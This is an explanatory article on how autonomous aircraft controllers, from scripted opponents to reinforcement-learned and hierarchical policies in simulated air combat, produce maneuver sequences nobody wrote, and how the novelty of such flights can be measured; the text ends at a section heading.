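# How autonomous aircraft can produce action sequences nobody programmed, and how designers verify them

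## What counts as an action sequence that nobody programmed

An autonomous aircraft has a controller instead of a pilot. The controller is software that turns sensor readings into commands for the engine and the control surfaces, the hinged panels on the wings and tail that make an aircraft roll, pitch and turn. Most controllers in service follow rules that people wrote. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) observed that autopilots and terrain-avoidance systems were still limited to such rules, which they attributed to a general lack of trust in artificial intelligence (AI).

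In another approach, researchers give a computer a goal and a search method. The computer runs a very large number of simulated flights and keeps the controllers that score well. The resulting controllers can fly maneuvers that appear nowhere in their designers' notes, and people then say that "nobody programmed" those maneuvers. That phrase covers several claims, one of which is true of almost any flight, while the others need evidence.

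### The control loop and the physics it works with

A controller runs in a loop. It reads the sensors, computes a command, sends it, and starts again, often many times a second. A small exercise from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment illustrates the terms for this loop. In *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)*, Strand, Gorton and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated wingman to hold a set position beside a lead aircraft. The *state* is the information the controller has at one moment, here four numbers: the course and speed of the point where the wingman should be, and the bearing and distance to that point. The *action* is what the controller commands, in this case a desired course and speed. The *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action. The *reward* is a score between 0 and 1 at each step, which is higher when the wingman is closer to its set position.

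Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise the total reward. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) gives the usual formal version of this goal, which is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards over time, meaning the sum averaged over any randomness in the flight. An action sequence is the list of actions a controller issues from the start of a flight to its end. A maneuver is a stretch of that list that people recognize and name, such as a loop.

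The trial and error happens in a simulator, a program that computes the next state from the current state and action. Some simulators include much more physics than others. The Norwegian one leaves out gravity and air pressure so that it runs fast, and caps how hard the aircraft can accelerate and turn. The F-16 simulator that Pope and colleagues used models motion in six degrees of freedom (three directions and three rotations). It accepts settings for the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times per simulated second.

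That simulator's state variables include the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Lift increases with this angle up to a critical value, around 15 degrees for many ordinary wings. Beyond that value the wing stalls, meaning the air no longer follows its upper surface, so lift falls and drag rises steeply. A wing can stall at any speed, but it is closer to stalling in slow flight because it needs a larger angle to hold the aircraft up.

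An aircraft can also exchange speed for height. Apart from the energy that the engine adds and drag removes, the sum *h* + *v*²/2*g* stays constant, where *h* is height, *v* is speed and *g* is the acceleration of gravity. An aircraft that slows from 200 to 100 meters per second in a climb gains about 1,530 meters, and it can dive to regain the speed. The order of commands therefore matters. A controller that uses up the aircraft's speed and height early in a flight has fewer options half a minute later, so how good a command is often depends on what follows it.

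### Four practice opponents, from scripted to learned

In 2019 and 2020 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest in which eight teams entered AI controllers for simulated one-on-one air combat. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory ran the simulator and built practice opponents. *AI Claims “Flawless Victory” Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight* (Trevithick, 2020) reported that the teams faced five types of these opponents on the first day of the final. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes four of the laboratory's opponents that are useful to compare in order, because a person wrote something different for each.

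"Zombie" stands in for a cruise missile. It flies straight and level at a fixed speed, and a person wrote its commands directly. "Rosie" makes small changes in height and speed on a timetable that a person wrote.

BUD FSM reacts to the other aircraft. FSM stands for finite-state machine, a program that is always in one of a short list of situations and moves between them when some condition holds. A person wrote the list, the conditions and the response to each situation. An opponent of this type might, for example, slow down sharply when another aircraft closes in from behind, so that the pursuer flies past. The scripted strategy sets a target heading, height and speed, and a conventional feedback controller calculates the stick and throttle positions needed to reach them. BUD FSM's code therefore contains the rule that generates the individual stick movements, but not the movements themselves.

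"AlphaMav0" learned by self-play, training against copies of itself. DeMay and colleagues describe this as happening "without human input", which is true of the maneuvers, since nobody wrote a list of situations or responses. But people did supply the simulator, the score, the learning algorithm and the win ratio a new version had to reach before it joined the pool of opponents. The laboratory also trained its learning agents on a curriculum, a series of easier tasks that led up to the full engagement.

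Some of the contestants' engineers built in more than that. Lockheed Martin's entry, described by Pope and colleagues, had three separately trained policies and a fourth that switched among them. The simulator's score came too seldom to learn from efficiently, so the team added rewards based on expert knowledge of air combat. DeMay and colleagues caution that this practice, called reward shaping, fixes part of the solution in advance and often encourages behavior the developer did not intend. A developer who rewards a certain angle of approach at every step has partly written the maneuver. Most real controllers fall somewhere between fully learned and fully programmed.

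### Why a new sequence alone is cheap

A controller that picks one of eight maneuvers every second for 60 seconds can produce 8⁶⁰ different sequences, or about 1.5 × 10⁵⁴. A computer that had simulated a billion of these one-minute flights every second since the Big Bang would have completed only about 4 × 10²⁶. A controller that picked each maneuver at random would almost certainly fly a sequence that no aircraft had ever flown, but it would fly very badly.

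Finer control makes the number of possible sequences far larger. An engagement in the AlphaDogfight simulator lasts up to 300 seconds. At 50 decisions a second, that is 15,000 decisions, each with four continuous settings. Even if every control had only ten positions, there would be 10⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. BUD FSM is scripted, but it too produces a sequence nobody has seen whenever its opponent flies a little differently, because the changed geometry alters its stick commands. We therefore cannot tell from a sequence's newness alone whether it came from a learned controller, a scripted one or random choice.

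### New to the code, to the training, to human practice

A claim worth checking has to name what the sequence is new in relation to.

A sequence is new relative to the code when no person wrote either the sequence or the rule that picks its steps. One practical test is whether an engineer can point to the lines responsible. For BUD FSM, an engineer can. Gorton and colleagues describe how developers build such scripts by interviewing experts, drawing up a conceptual model of what the experts know, and turning the model into a decision tree or a finite-state machine. In a neural network, the reasons for an action are only implicit in numerical weights that training sets. Each of Lockheed Martin's low-level policies had a single hidden layer of 12,288 units, and no line in it corresponds to an instruction such as "turn now".

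Learned controllers pass this test almost automatically, and passing it is little evidence that the flying is unusual. For example, *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (November 2026) used 30 recordings of a Brazilian Air Force pilot flying one climb-and-dive maneuver in an F-16 simulator to train neural networks to reproduce the pilot's pitch, roll and throttle inputs. Nobody wrote the resulting rule, but it was meant to fly as the pilot had. Controllers trained without demonstrations may also learn familiar maneuvers. DeMay and colleagues report that after four months, the leading AlphaDogfight teams' algorithms flew in ways that resembled basic fighter maneuvers, the standard repertoire of fighter pilots.

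A flight can also be new in a separate sense, relative to training, if the policy meets states it never encountered while learning or passes through known states in a new order. The Brazilian recordings all began from the same starting point, so a flight from anywhere else would be new to the networks. DeMay and colleagues expected a properly trained agent to react competently to opponents it had never fought, because it would have learned responses to states rather than to particular opponents. That expectation is reasonable when the new states are close to the old ones, but training doesn't guarantee a sensible command in states far from them, which is why this kind of novelty worries the people who have to vouch for a controller's safety.

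An action sequence can also be new relative to human practice. Most people mean this when they say that an AI has invented a maneuver, and it is the hardest kind of novelty to establish. In the AlphaDogfight final of August 2020, an AI controller from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign "Banger", by five engagements to none. The business and technology site Verdict reported that after the fourth loss, the pilot said a fighter pilot's usual methods weren't working. According to Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*, the AI repeatedly flew head-on at its opponents, and pilots at the event pointed out that this would violate the regulations for training flights.

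That is good evidence that the AI flew outside pilots' normal habits. But pilots evidently knew the head-on pass well enough to have a rule against it, so this is weak evidence that the AI found a maneuver unknown to people. The AI also had perfect information about both aircraft, which DeMay and colleagues list among the contest's unrealistic features. A familiar maneuver can produce results that human pilots have never seen when it is flown with information they lack.

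The kind of novelty that is useful depends on the job. Opponents in a pilot-training simulator should behave like people, and Gorton and colleagues criticize today's scripted opponents as predictable and unrealistic. They also see promise in agents that explore new strategies with few restrictions, which could help people who develop tactics.

### Measuring how new a flight is

Hardly any two flights match exactly, so novelty relative to training or to human practice has to be a matter of degree. A measure from evolutionary computing fits the purpose. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, describe each behavior of a simulated robot by a few numbers and score a new behavior by its mean distance to the *k* most similar earlier ones:

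ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, μ₁) + dist(*x*, μ₂) + … + dist(*x*, μₖ)]

Here *x* is the new behavior, μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbors among the earlier behaviors, and the experimenter picks *k*. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) uses the same average and calls the numbers that represent a behavior its "behavior descriptor". A high score means the behavior lies in a sparsely visited region.

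Three plausible descriptors of a flight are the aircraft's lowest speed, highest angle of attack and total change of heading. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Flight | Lowest speed | Highest angle of attack | Heading change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier: gentle turn | 180 m/s | 5° | 90° |
| Earlier: hard turn | 140 m/s | 15° | 180° |
| Earlier: climbing reversal | 100 m/s | 15° | 180° |
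| New: slow, steep reversal | 60 m/s | 45° | 180° |
| New: wide full circle | 180 m/s | 5° | 360° |

Speeds and angles can't be added directly, so the calculation needs a common unit. Here, 20 m/s of speed, 5° of angle of attack and 45° of heading each count as one unit, the distance is the sum of the three differences, and *k* is 2. The steep reversal differs from the climbing reversal by 2 units of speed and 6 of angle of attack, a distance of 8. Its distance from the hard turn is 4 + 6 = 10, so the mean is 9. The full circle is 6 units from the gentle turn, all of it heading, and 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 units from the hard turn, for a mean of 7. By this measure the steep reversal is the more novel flight, which seems right because the aircraft went far past the angle at which most wings stall, while the full circle is only a longer gentle turn.

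If the description leaves out angle of attack, the steep reversal's score falls to 3 and the circle's only to 6, so the circle comes out as newer. With heading change alone, the steep reversal scores zero, as if it had already happened twice. The choice of units can also change which maneuver ranks as newer. With all three descriptors, counting 15° of heading as one unit instead of 45° raises the circle's score to 17 and leaves the reversal's at 9. All of these scores are calculated correctly, but each depends on a person's decision about which differences between flights matter.

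Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that the measure must fit the domain. In their maze experiment, they described each robot only by where it ended up, because the task was to reach a place. Two robots stuck in the same corner counted as alike however they had got there. For an aircraft, the route may be all that matters. The three descriptors in the table also discard order, so a flight that slows down and then turns can have the same numbers as one that turns and then slows down. If each descriptor has ten bands, the 1.5 × 10⁵⁴ sequences counted earlier fall into at most 1,000 kinds of flight. This loss of detail is deliberate, because without it nearly every flight would count as new.

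The choice of earlier flights matters as much as the choice of descriptors. The score measures novelty relative to training if the record contains the training flights, and relative to human practice if it contains flights by human pilots. If the record gains one flight in which a test pilot flew the same slow, steep reversal, the reversal's nearest distance drops to 0 and its score drops from 9 to 4. A claim that no human has flown a maneuver is therefore only as reliable as the record of human flights. No such score exists for novelty relative to the code, so somebody has to read the code to assess it.

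In *AutoQD*, Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025) object that hand-made descriptors confine a search to the kinds of variety its designer already had in mind. Their method finds descriptors without a person choosing them. It characterizes a policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy visits each pairing of state and action, with later visits counting for less. Under standard assumptions, two different policies never share the same occupancy measure. The method turns samples of these visits into a long list of numbers for each policy, so that the distance between two lists approximates the difference between the two policies. It then compresses the lists into a few descriptors, giving policies with higher scores more influence. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis tested the method on six simulated control tasks, most of them from a standard robotics benchmark, but not on aircraft.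 The method removes much of the hand work, but a person still sets the scale at which two states count as similar and decides which quantities make up the state.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

People have long argued that no machine can produce anything new. In the 1840s Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine could not create anything of its own, but could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform." She noted that it could still solve a formula nobody had worked out, as long as people knew the series of operations to go through, so its results would not all be known beforehand.

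The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) discussed the remark in his essay on whether machines can think. He granted that Lovelace had seen no evidence of a machine that could learn, but replied that this did not show such a machine to be impossible. He also answered two variants of the objection. The first was that a machine can "never do anything really new". Turing replied that people can hardly be certain of their own originality either, since their work may have grown from what they were taught. He thought the second variant, that a machine can never "take us by surprise", was better because experience could test it, but in his experience it was false. Machines often surprised him, mostly because he had not calculated carefully enough what they would do. He thought this claim rested on the mistaken assumption that whoever grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once.

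Lovelace's remark holds at one level for a learned flight controller. People ordered the arithmetic that produces every command, and they wrote the simulator, reward and learning rule behind it, so a badly chosen reward is a human mistake. But her phrase "know how to order" no longer fits the maneuver itself. AlphaMav0's developers knew how to order a search, which is different from knowing how to order the flying it found. Turing foresaw this situation when he wrote that a learning machine's teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict the machine's behavior.

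His appeal to surprise is weaker support for novelty than it may look, because surprise depends on the observer. He half conceded this when he attributed his own surprise to hurried calculation. A wiring fault or the roll of a die can surprise an engineer, and a patient engineer might foresee a maneuver that no pilot has ever flown. The nearest-neighbor score also involves arbitrary choices, but they are written down, so others can dispute them.

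### Acting in new ways without changing

Turing also asked how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules already describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it. He answered that the rules of the learning procedure stay fixed, while learning changes more limited rules that hold only temporarily. In a learned aircraft controller, these temporary rules are the policy's weights, and a designer can choose when they stop changing.

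If they stop before release, the policy is frozen. Strand and colleagues explain that once the learning algorithm in their system is switched off, the policy still produces new actions, but the resulting states and rewards no longer refine it. The AlphaDogfight controllers flew under the same restriction. The technology news site DIGIT reported that the rules did not allow them to learn from experience during the missions. When Banger changed tactics in the fifth engagement and pulled away in hard turns, Heron's controller flew a different fight from the previous four because its unchanged policy was responding to different states.

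A frozen policy can look adaptive in other ways too. Some policies draw each action at random, so the same state may produce different commands, though the odds stay fixed. Others carry a memory from one step to the next, so their output depends on what came earlier in the flight as well as on the current readings. The long short-term memory network, one of the types that *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* tried on the pilot's recordings, works this way. In both cases the weights don't change during flight, and engineers can run the identical policy through as many simulated flights as their resources allow. A controller that keeps learning in flight changes its weights, so by landing it is no longer running the policy that engineers tested, and it may respond differently on different days to the same state with the same history.

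## How the set of available actions limits what a controller can compose

A search can only combine the actions that designers give it. The simulated Norwegian wingman described earlier commands a course and a speed. It has no command that raises the nose, so no amount of training could teach it to fly a loop. Designers choose the actions before training starts, and their choice determines what new behavior the controller can reach. It also affects how long the search takes and how easily a person can follow the result.

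### Three levels of command

At the lowest level, the controller moves the stick, rudder and throttle directly, many times a second. One level up, it sets target values such as a heading and leaves the stick movements to a feedback controller, as BUD FSM does. At the highest level, it picks whole maneuvers from a library, and stored code carries out each one.

The table compares the number of possible sequences in a five-minute flight. The choices are invented for illustration.

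| Level | Choices at each decision | Decisions in 300 seconds | Possible sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stick, rudder and throttle | 10 positions for each of 4 controls | 15,000 | 10⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| Target values | 10 values each for heading, height and speed | 300 | 10⁹⁰⁰ |
| Maneuver library | 8 maneuvers | 30 | about 10²⁷ |

Raw commands can produce any flight the simulated aircraft is capable of, including slides and stalls that nobody would put in a library (though some simulators replace an impossible command with a feasible one). Almost all sequences of raw commands are useless. A search that begins by moving the controls at random mostly makes the aircraft shake, because each push lasts a fiftieth of a second and the next one tends to cancel it. Flying a loop takes hundreds of consistent control settings in a row. The log is columns of numbers, so a person usually has to replay the flight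 to see what happened.

When its actions are target values, the controller can only produce flights that the feedback controller underneath can fly. If that feedback controller always keeps the wing below its stalling angle, the search cannot produce the slow, steep reversal in the earlier novelty example, however good it is. In return, the aircraft stays under control while the search is still making random choices, and the log lists goals such as "descend to 3,000 meters".

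When a controller chooses from a library of maneuvers, a single random choice can produce a complete loop. This makes the search much shorter, and a pilot can read the log without help. But anything new has to come from the order, timing and settings of maneuvers that people already know. The controller also can't react halfway through a maneuver unless its designers let it interrupt the maneuver.

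### Looking ahead without learning

NASA's Langley Research Center had to make this choice around 1970, when it wanted a computer opponent for its air combat simulator. Burgin, Fogel and Phelps (1975), in *An Adaptive Maneuvering Logic Computer Program*, described the program their company built for it. They first considered a library of classical maneuvers, with rules for when to fly each one, but saw serious drawbacks. The rules would have needed rewriting for every new type of aircraft. The textbook conditions were too vague to program, since one manual told pilots to start a maneuver "when it becomes apparent" that they couldn't stay inside the other aircraft's turn. And fighter pilots told them that they rarely complete a classical maneuver, because the situation keeps changing.

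The developers chose pieces smaller than named maneuvers. An "elemental maneuver" in their program is a setting of bank angle, thrust and load factor, which is lift divided by weight and determines how tightly the aircraft turns. These settings are targets. When the program specifies a bank angle, the simulated aircraft rolls to it. A pilot watching a sequence of elemental maneuvers may recognize a named maneuver, but the program doesn't store any named maneuvers.

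The program makes a decision every half second to two seconds. It predicts the opponent's position, typically two to four seconds ahead, by fitting a curve through three past positions and extending it. Then it sets up a handful of trial maneuvers for its own aircraft. If the aircraft is already turning, the standard trials are to continue the turn, fly straight, or turn as hard as possible in a plane tilted slightly to either side of the present one. The program adds other trials when they apply, such as a turn toward the opponent's predicted position. For each trial, it predicts where its own aircraft would end up and checks the result against 15 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it would be behind the opponent. Each condition met adds its weight to the trial's score, and the weights were usually all set to one. The program flies the trial with the highest score.

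With five trials a second, a 100-second engagement has 5¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹. The program makes only 500 predictions in that time because it never predicts more than a few seconds ahead.

In December 1973 two people flew against the program in simulated F-4 fighters. The side that held a position of advantage for longer won. The program beat a Navy pilot nine times, lost four times and drew twice. Against a NASA engineer with long experience in the simulator, it won ten times, lost three times and drew once. According to one comment from the trials, the program sometimes flew unexpected maneuvers, which tended to confuse the pilot.

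A program without any learning had therefore composed sequences that nobody had written down. These sequences were still not new relative to the code in the strict sense, because people wrote the 15 questions and an engineer could trace each choice back to the answers. But people wrote a way for the NASA program to judge responses, instead of writing the responses themselves as they had for BUD FSM.

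The scores somewhat overstate the program's skill, because its level of command let it skip a problem the human pilots had to solve, that of keeping the aircraft under control. Its aircraft could roll quickly while turning hard at low speed and never lost control. A real F-4 flown that way is likely to spin, and the Navy pilot's simulated F-4 did spin in five of the 15 engagements. Burgin and colleagues proposed to remove this advantage by making the program work through the elevator, ailerons and rudder, with a feedback controller in between.

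They also explained that it sometimes lost because it tried a good maneuver but scored it wrongly. In other cases, the best maneuver was not among those it tried, so better scoring could not have helped. Developers could add the missing maneuver, but the computers of the time could test only a limited number in real time.

### Reassembling rules that experts wrote

Dynamic scripting adds learning, but people still write every response. Pieter Spronck and colleagues developed it for computer games, and Armon Toubman of the Netherlands Aerospace Centre later applied it to the simulated opponents that fighter pilots train against. Experts write rules that each pair a condition with a response, such as turning hard when another aircraft is close behind. Every rule has a weight, and before an engagement the program draws a few rules at random, favoring those with higher weights, to form the script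 for that flight. Afterward it raises the weights of the rules it used if the flight went well and lowers them if it went badly. The other rules' weights shift the opposite way, so the total stays the same.

Choosing six rules per script from a stock of 30 gives 593,775 possible scripts, few enough for learning to make progress after a modest number of engagements. An instructor can print out the winning script and read it. It may combine responses in a way no expert had thought of, but each response came from an expert. Dynamic scripting will never find the best response if it is missing from the stock, and the NASA program has the same limitation.

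### Separately trained policies and a selector

Pope and colleagues objected that many earlier learning agents for air combat chose only among high-level behaviors, which limited the range of behavior the agents could produce and possibly how well they could fly. Their agent, Lockheed Martin's PHANG-MAN, moves the controls directly but divides the learning between two layers.

Each of the three policies in the lower layer can set all four controls 50 times a second, and all three receive the same information. They differ in their rewards and in the positions from which their training flights began:

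- The "control zone" policy earned its reward mainly for reaching a place behind the opponent from which the opponent could not dislodge it. Fighter pilots helped to design this reward. The policy trained from the widest range of starting positions, about half of them random.
- The "aggressive shooter" earned reward for pointing at the opponent from any direction, and more of it at close range.
- The "conservative shooter" had a similar reward that did not grow at close range, so it tended to hold a safer position and accept smaller gains.

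Both shooters began their training flights with one aircraft already in a scoring position so that the policies could often practice these moments, which are short and rare in ordinary flights. Training a low-level policy to its best performance took up to a month.

The team then froze all three low-level policies and trained the selector that switches among them. It chooses ten times a second, or once for every five commands from the lower layer. Freezing the policies made the selector's task easier because their behavior didn't change while it learned to choose among them. The selector's reward stayed close to the contest's scoring, with a small penalty for pointing away from the opponent and another for flying too low. Each low-level policy had already learned to avoid the ground, but Pope and colleagues included the height penalty in case the selector learned risky combinations of switches,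 since policies that are safe individually can be unsafe in sequence. Training the selector took up to a week.

A selector that chooses among three frozen policies ten times a second for 300 seconds can make about 10¹⁴³¹ different sequences of selections, far fewer than the 10⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of raw commands. If each policy gives one command per situation, the selector has at most three commands to choose from, so it can't produce a control movement that none of the three would make. It can still produce new flights, because switching policies can put the aircraft in situations that the next policy would not have reached by itself.

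By switching between policies, the selector won at least as often as the best single policy against every opponent in the team's evaluation, and considerably more often against many of them. The version the team entered in the contest won 191 and lost 57 of 300 test engagements against an early version of the agent and the two shooter policies, while the first version had won 157 and lost 105. Between the two versions, the team had added a third low-level policy, trained the control zone policy for longer and changed the selector's reward, so the improvement can't be credited to any one change.

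In the AlphaDogfight Trials, PHANG-MAN came second of eight, losing the final to Heron Systems. PHANG-MAN also beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course by five engagements to none. Pope and colleagues report that it took aggressive chances from head-on and from the side, and exploited the pilot's mistakes. The team notes that the shooters learned to approach from every side, including head-on, because their reward for pointing at the opponent ignored which way the opponent was facing.

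Direct control was also unexpectedly fragile. Given the same inputs, the same networks produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million between graphics processors. These differences recurred 50 times a second and grew until the simulated F-16 flew a different path, which sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team therefore cut the inputs to six decimal places and the commands to two, which replaced continuous control with a very fine grid.

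Designers can interpret PHANG-MAN's flights only at the level of the selector's choices among policies. Plots of these choices show when it switched from positioning to shooting and how the mix of policies changes with the opponent. The policies themselves are as opaque as any large network.

### Hierarchies for groups of aircraft

*Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) applies the same design to teams, training mixed groups of simulated F-16s and older, slower A-4s. Each type has three low-level policies, named "attack", "engage" and "defend". A "commander" assigns one of these policies to each aircraft for at most 15 low-level steps, based on information about that aircraft, its two closest opponents and its nearest teammate. The commander does not operate the flight controls directly.

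The researchers trained the low-level policies in one-on-one flights, in four stages. The opponents flew to random points in the first stage, chased the learner in the second, and were copies of it in the third. In the fourth, they were a mixture of all the policies from the third. The researchers then froze these policies and trained the commanders in three-against-three engagements. In 1,000 test engagements at each size, the hierarchical teams won 90% at three against three, 87% at five against five and 83% at ten against ten. The same commanders could handle the larger groups without retraining because every aircraft of a type shares one commander policy.

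For comparison, the researchers trained a "flat" policy that controls each aircraft directly, with no commander. It won 0% of its engagements at every size and lost at least 94%. But this policy was also trained without the stages, against strong opponents from the start, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of having two layers from the benefit of easier early training. A flat policy trained in the same four stages might have done much better.

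The win rates are more informative because both sides had the same set of behaviors. The opposing aircraft flew with the same kinds of trained low-level policies but picked them at random in fixed proportions, with "attack" 70% of the time, so the commanders' advantage came from choosing well. "Attack" made up 76% of the commanders' selections in the smallest battles and 72% in the largest, while "defend" rose from 4% to 7%, which Selmonaj and colleagues interpret as growing caution. They acknowledge that relying on fixed low-level policies may limit how well the teams adapt to new or fast-changing situations.

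### Letting the learner form its own vocabulary

In all of these designs, a person chose the building blocks. Jung, Son and colleagues (2026) had the training process form them instead in *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation*. Their method, TART, is for controllers that must combine a discrete decision, such as whether to use one of a few defensive countermeasures, with continuous movement of the controls.

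Ten times per simulated second, the controller makes the discrete decision, and a neural network then condenses that decision and the last few states into a list of numbers. The program replaces this list with the nearest entry in a codebook, a table of such lists learned in training. Another network uses that entry and the current state to set the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle. Training moves the list for each moment closer to a list that summarizes the maneuver that followed, and away from the lists for maneuvers at other moments. Situations that lead to similar flying should therefore end up near the same codebook entry, which the researchers call a "tactical mode".

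A codebook entry only influences a network that can still issue any combination of control settings, whereas PHANG-MAN's selector gives control of the aircraft to a fixed policy. The codebook therefore adds some structure to the search without strictly limiting what it can find.

Jung and colleagues tested TART on three maze tasks and three air combat tasks. Its average success rate across all six was 87.2%, compared with 77.4% for the best existing method. In air combat, it scored 94.8%, 90.8% and 76.8% on the easy, medium and hard tasks, while the best competitor on each scored 87.8%, 77.6% and 65.4%. The codebook accounts for only part of this lead. When the researchers removed the part of training that shapes it, the air combat scores fell to 91.8%, 89.8% and 70.8%, still higher than any competitor's. All the flights were simulated, and the opponents did not learn during training or testing.

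The researchers describe the codebook as interpretable and show example flights in which different entries produce different maneuvers from the same conditions. But each entry is an unnamed list of numbers, so someone has to watch many flights to work out what it stands for, and it may not match an idea pilots already have. Selmonaj and colleagues had defined "defend" beforehand, so they could report how often their teams chose it.

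### A claim of tactics "beyond human knowledge"

Zhu, Kuang and colleagues returned to the maneuver library in *Mastering air combat game with deep reinforcement learning*, a 2023 preprint. They built a set of complete tactical maneuvers from existing air combat knowledge, gave each one adjustable settings, and trained a policy to choose among them. Pilots had told NASA's contractors that the situation changes before a maneuver is finished. To deal with this, the program interrupts the current maneuver when the number of threats to the aircraft changes, and the policy chooses again.

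Zhu and colleagues state that by combining these maneuvers flexibly, "some tactics beyond human knowledge can be realized." This is possible, since the NASA program confused pilots using only turns and straight flight, which shows that familiar maneuvers can form an unfamiliar sequence. But Zhu and colleagues set out to compare their policy with other programs, namely rule-based finite-state machines, a game tree that predicts the opponent's moves, and standard reinforcement learning methods. Beating these programs is evidence that the policy flies well, but it is little evidence that the tactics are beyond human knowledge, because a policy could win every engagement with tactics from a training manual.

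They also claim less when they summarize the experiments, saying that the agent makes reasonable decisions and adapts its tactics. To support the stronger claim, they would need to compare the flights with a large record of human ones, or show them to experienced pilots who didn't know which came from the program and ask whether they recognized the tactics.

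## How reinforcement learning builds sequences by trial and error

The NASA program of the 1970s predicted at most a few seconds ahead, so it could not compare a small loss now with a larger gain half a minute later. Reinforcement learning can do this without predicting the whole flight. It estimates how well flights tend to go after each action, and corrects that estimate over many simulated flights.

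### The return and the value of an action

The *return* is the sum of the rewards that follow a decision, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward right after the decision, r₂ is the next one, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 3 that arrives one step later counts as 2.7.

The *value* of an action, written Q(s, a), is the return to expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and continuing from there. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates what each action is worth if the best available actions follow it. After every step it changes one estimate:

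Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The new state is s′, and "max" is the highest current estimate among the actions available there. The bracketed term is the gap between the latest evidence and the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of that gap to close.

In an invented example, the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the learning rate α is 0.5. An aircraft can "turn now", which earns a reward of 1 and ends the exercise, or "climb", which earns 0 but allows a "diving turn" that earns 3. All the value estimates start at zero, and the aircraft follows every climb with a diving turn.

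| After try | Turn now | Climb | Diving turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.675 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 1.35 | 2.625 |

The first climb earns no reward and leads to a state whose estimated value is still 0, so the climb's estimate stays at 0. The dive that follows raises the dive's estimate to 1.5. The second climb uses that value to raise its own estimate to 0.5 × 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.675. By the third climb, the dive's estimate is 2.25, so the climb's estimate rises to 0.675 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 2.25 − 0.675) = 1.35, which is higher than the value of turning. A policy that picks the highest estimate now climbs and then dives, although people specified only the three maneuvers and their rewards.

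In this simple form of learning, a reward's effect moves back only one step per attempt. If the only reward comes at the end of a ten-step sequence, it takes ten attempts for that reward to affect the first decision.

The choice also depends on the discount factor, γ. If γ were below one third, the delayed 3 would be worth less than 1, and the aircraft would always turn. At 50 decisions a second, a γ of 0.9 shrinks a reward one second away to about 0.5% of its value, too little to make a slow maneuver the better choice. With a γ of 0.999, a reward 30 seconds away keeps 22% of its value.

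### Neural networks and continuous controls

A table of values soon becomes too large to use. If 20 numbers describe the aircraft's state and each is divided into only ten bands, the table needs 10²⁰ rows. A neural network can replace the table because training it on one state also changes its estimates for similar states. The software must still find the best setting of four continuous controls at every step.

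Policy-gradient methods avoid that search by adjusting the policy directly. The policy network gives a probability to each possible action, and the program draws one at random. After a batch of flights, the algorithm changes the network's weights θ in this direction:

change in θ ∝ average of G × ∇ log π(a | s)

The term π(a | s) is the probability of action *a* in state *s*, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would raise it fastest. Training most strongly reinforces actions with high returns. It requires only a measure of how well the sampled actions turned out, so nobody has to know the right action.

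Returns are noisy because a lucky starting position makes every action in a flight look good. Actor-critic methods address this by training two networks: the actor, which is the policy, and the critic, which estimates the expected return. The algorithm makes an action more likely only if its return exceeds the critic's estimate. Suppose the policy turns and climbs equally often, and always dives after a climb. The critic's estimate should settle near 1.85, the average of the returns for turning (1) and climbing (2.7). Climbing exceeds that estimate by 0.85 and turning falls short by the same amount, so training makes climbing more likely even though the climb itself brings no reward.

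*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) repeatedly mentions two actor-critic algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits how much one update can change the policy. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which Lockheed Martin's team used for PHANG-MAN, adds a reward bonus for keeping actions unpredictable.

Without the bonus, a policy that comes to strongly favor one action stops trying alternatives. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes the aim as succeeding at the task "while acting as randomly as possible." The algorithm measures randomness by entropy, −Σ π log π, which is 0.69 for an even choice between two actions and 0.06 for a 99-to-1 choice. A setting called the temperature controls the weight of entropy relative to reward. If turning has a value of 1 and climbing has a value of 2.7, the ideal policy turns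 15% of the time at a temperature of 1, but only about once in 4,900 decisions at a temperature of 0.2. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) points out that a temperature of zero removes the bonus and restores the ordinary objective.

### Why exploration decides which sequences turn up

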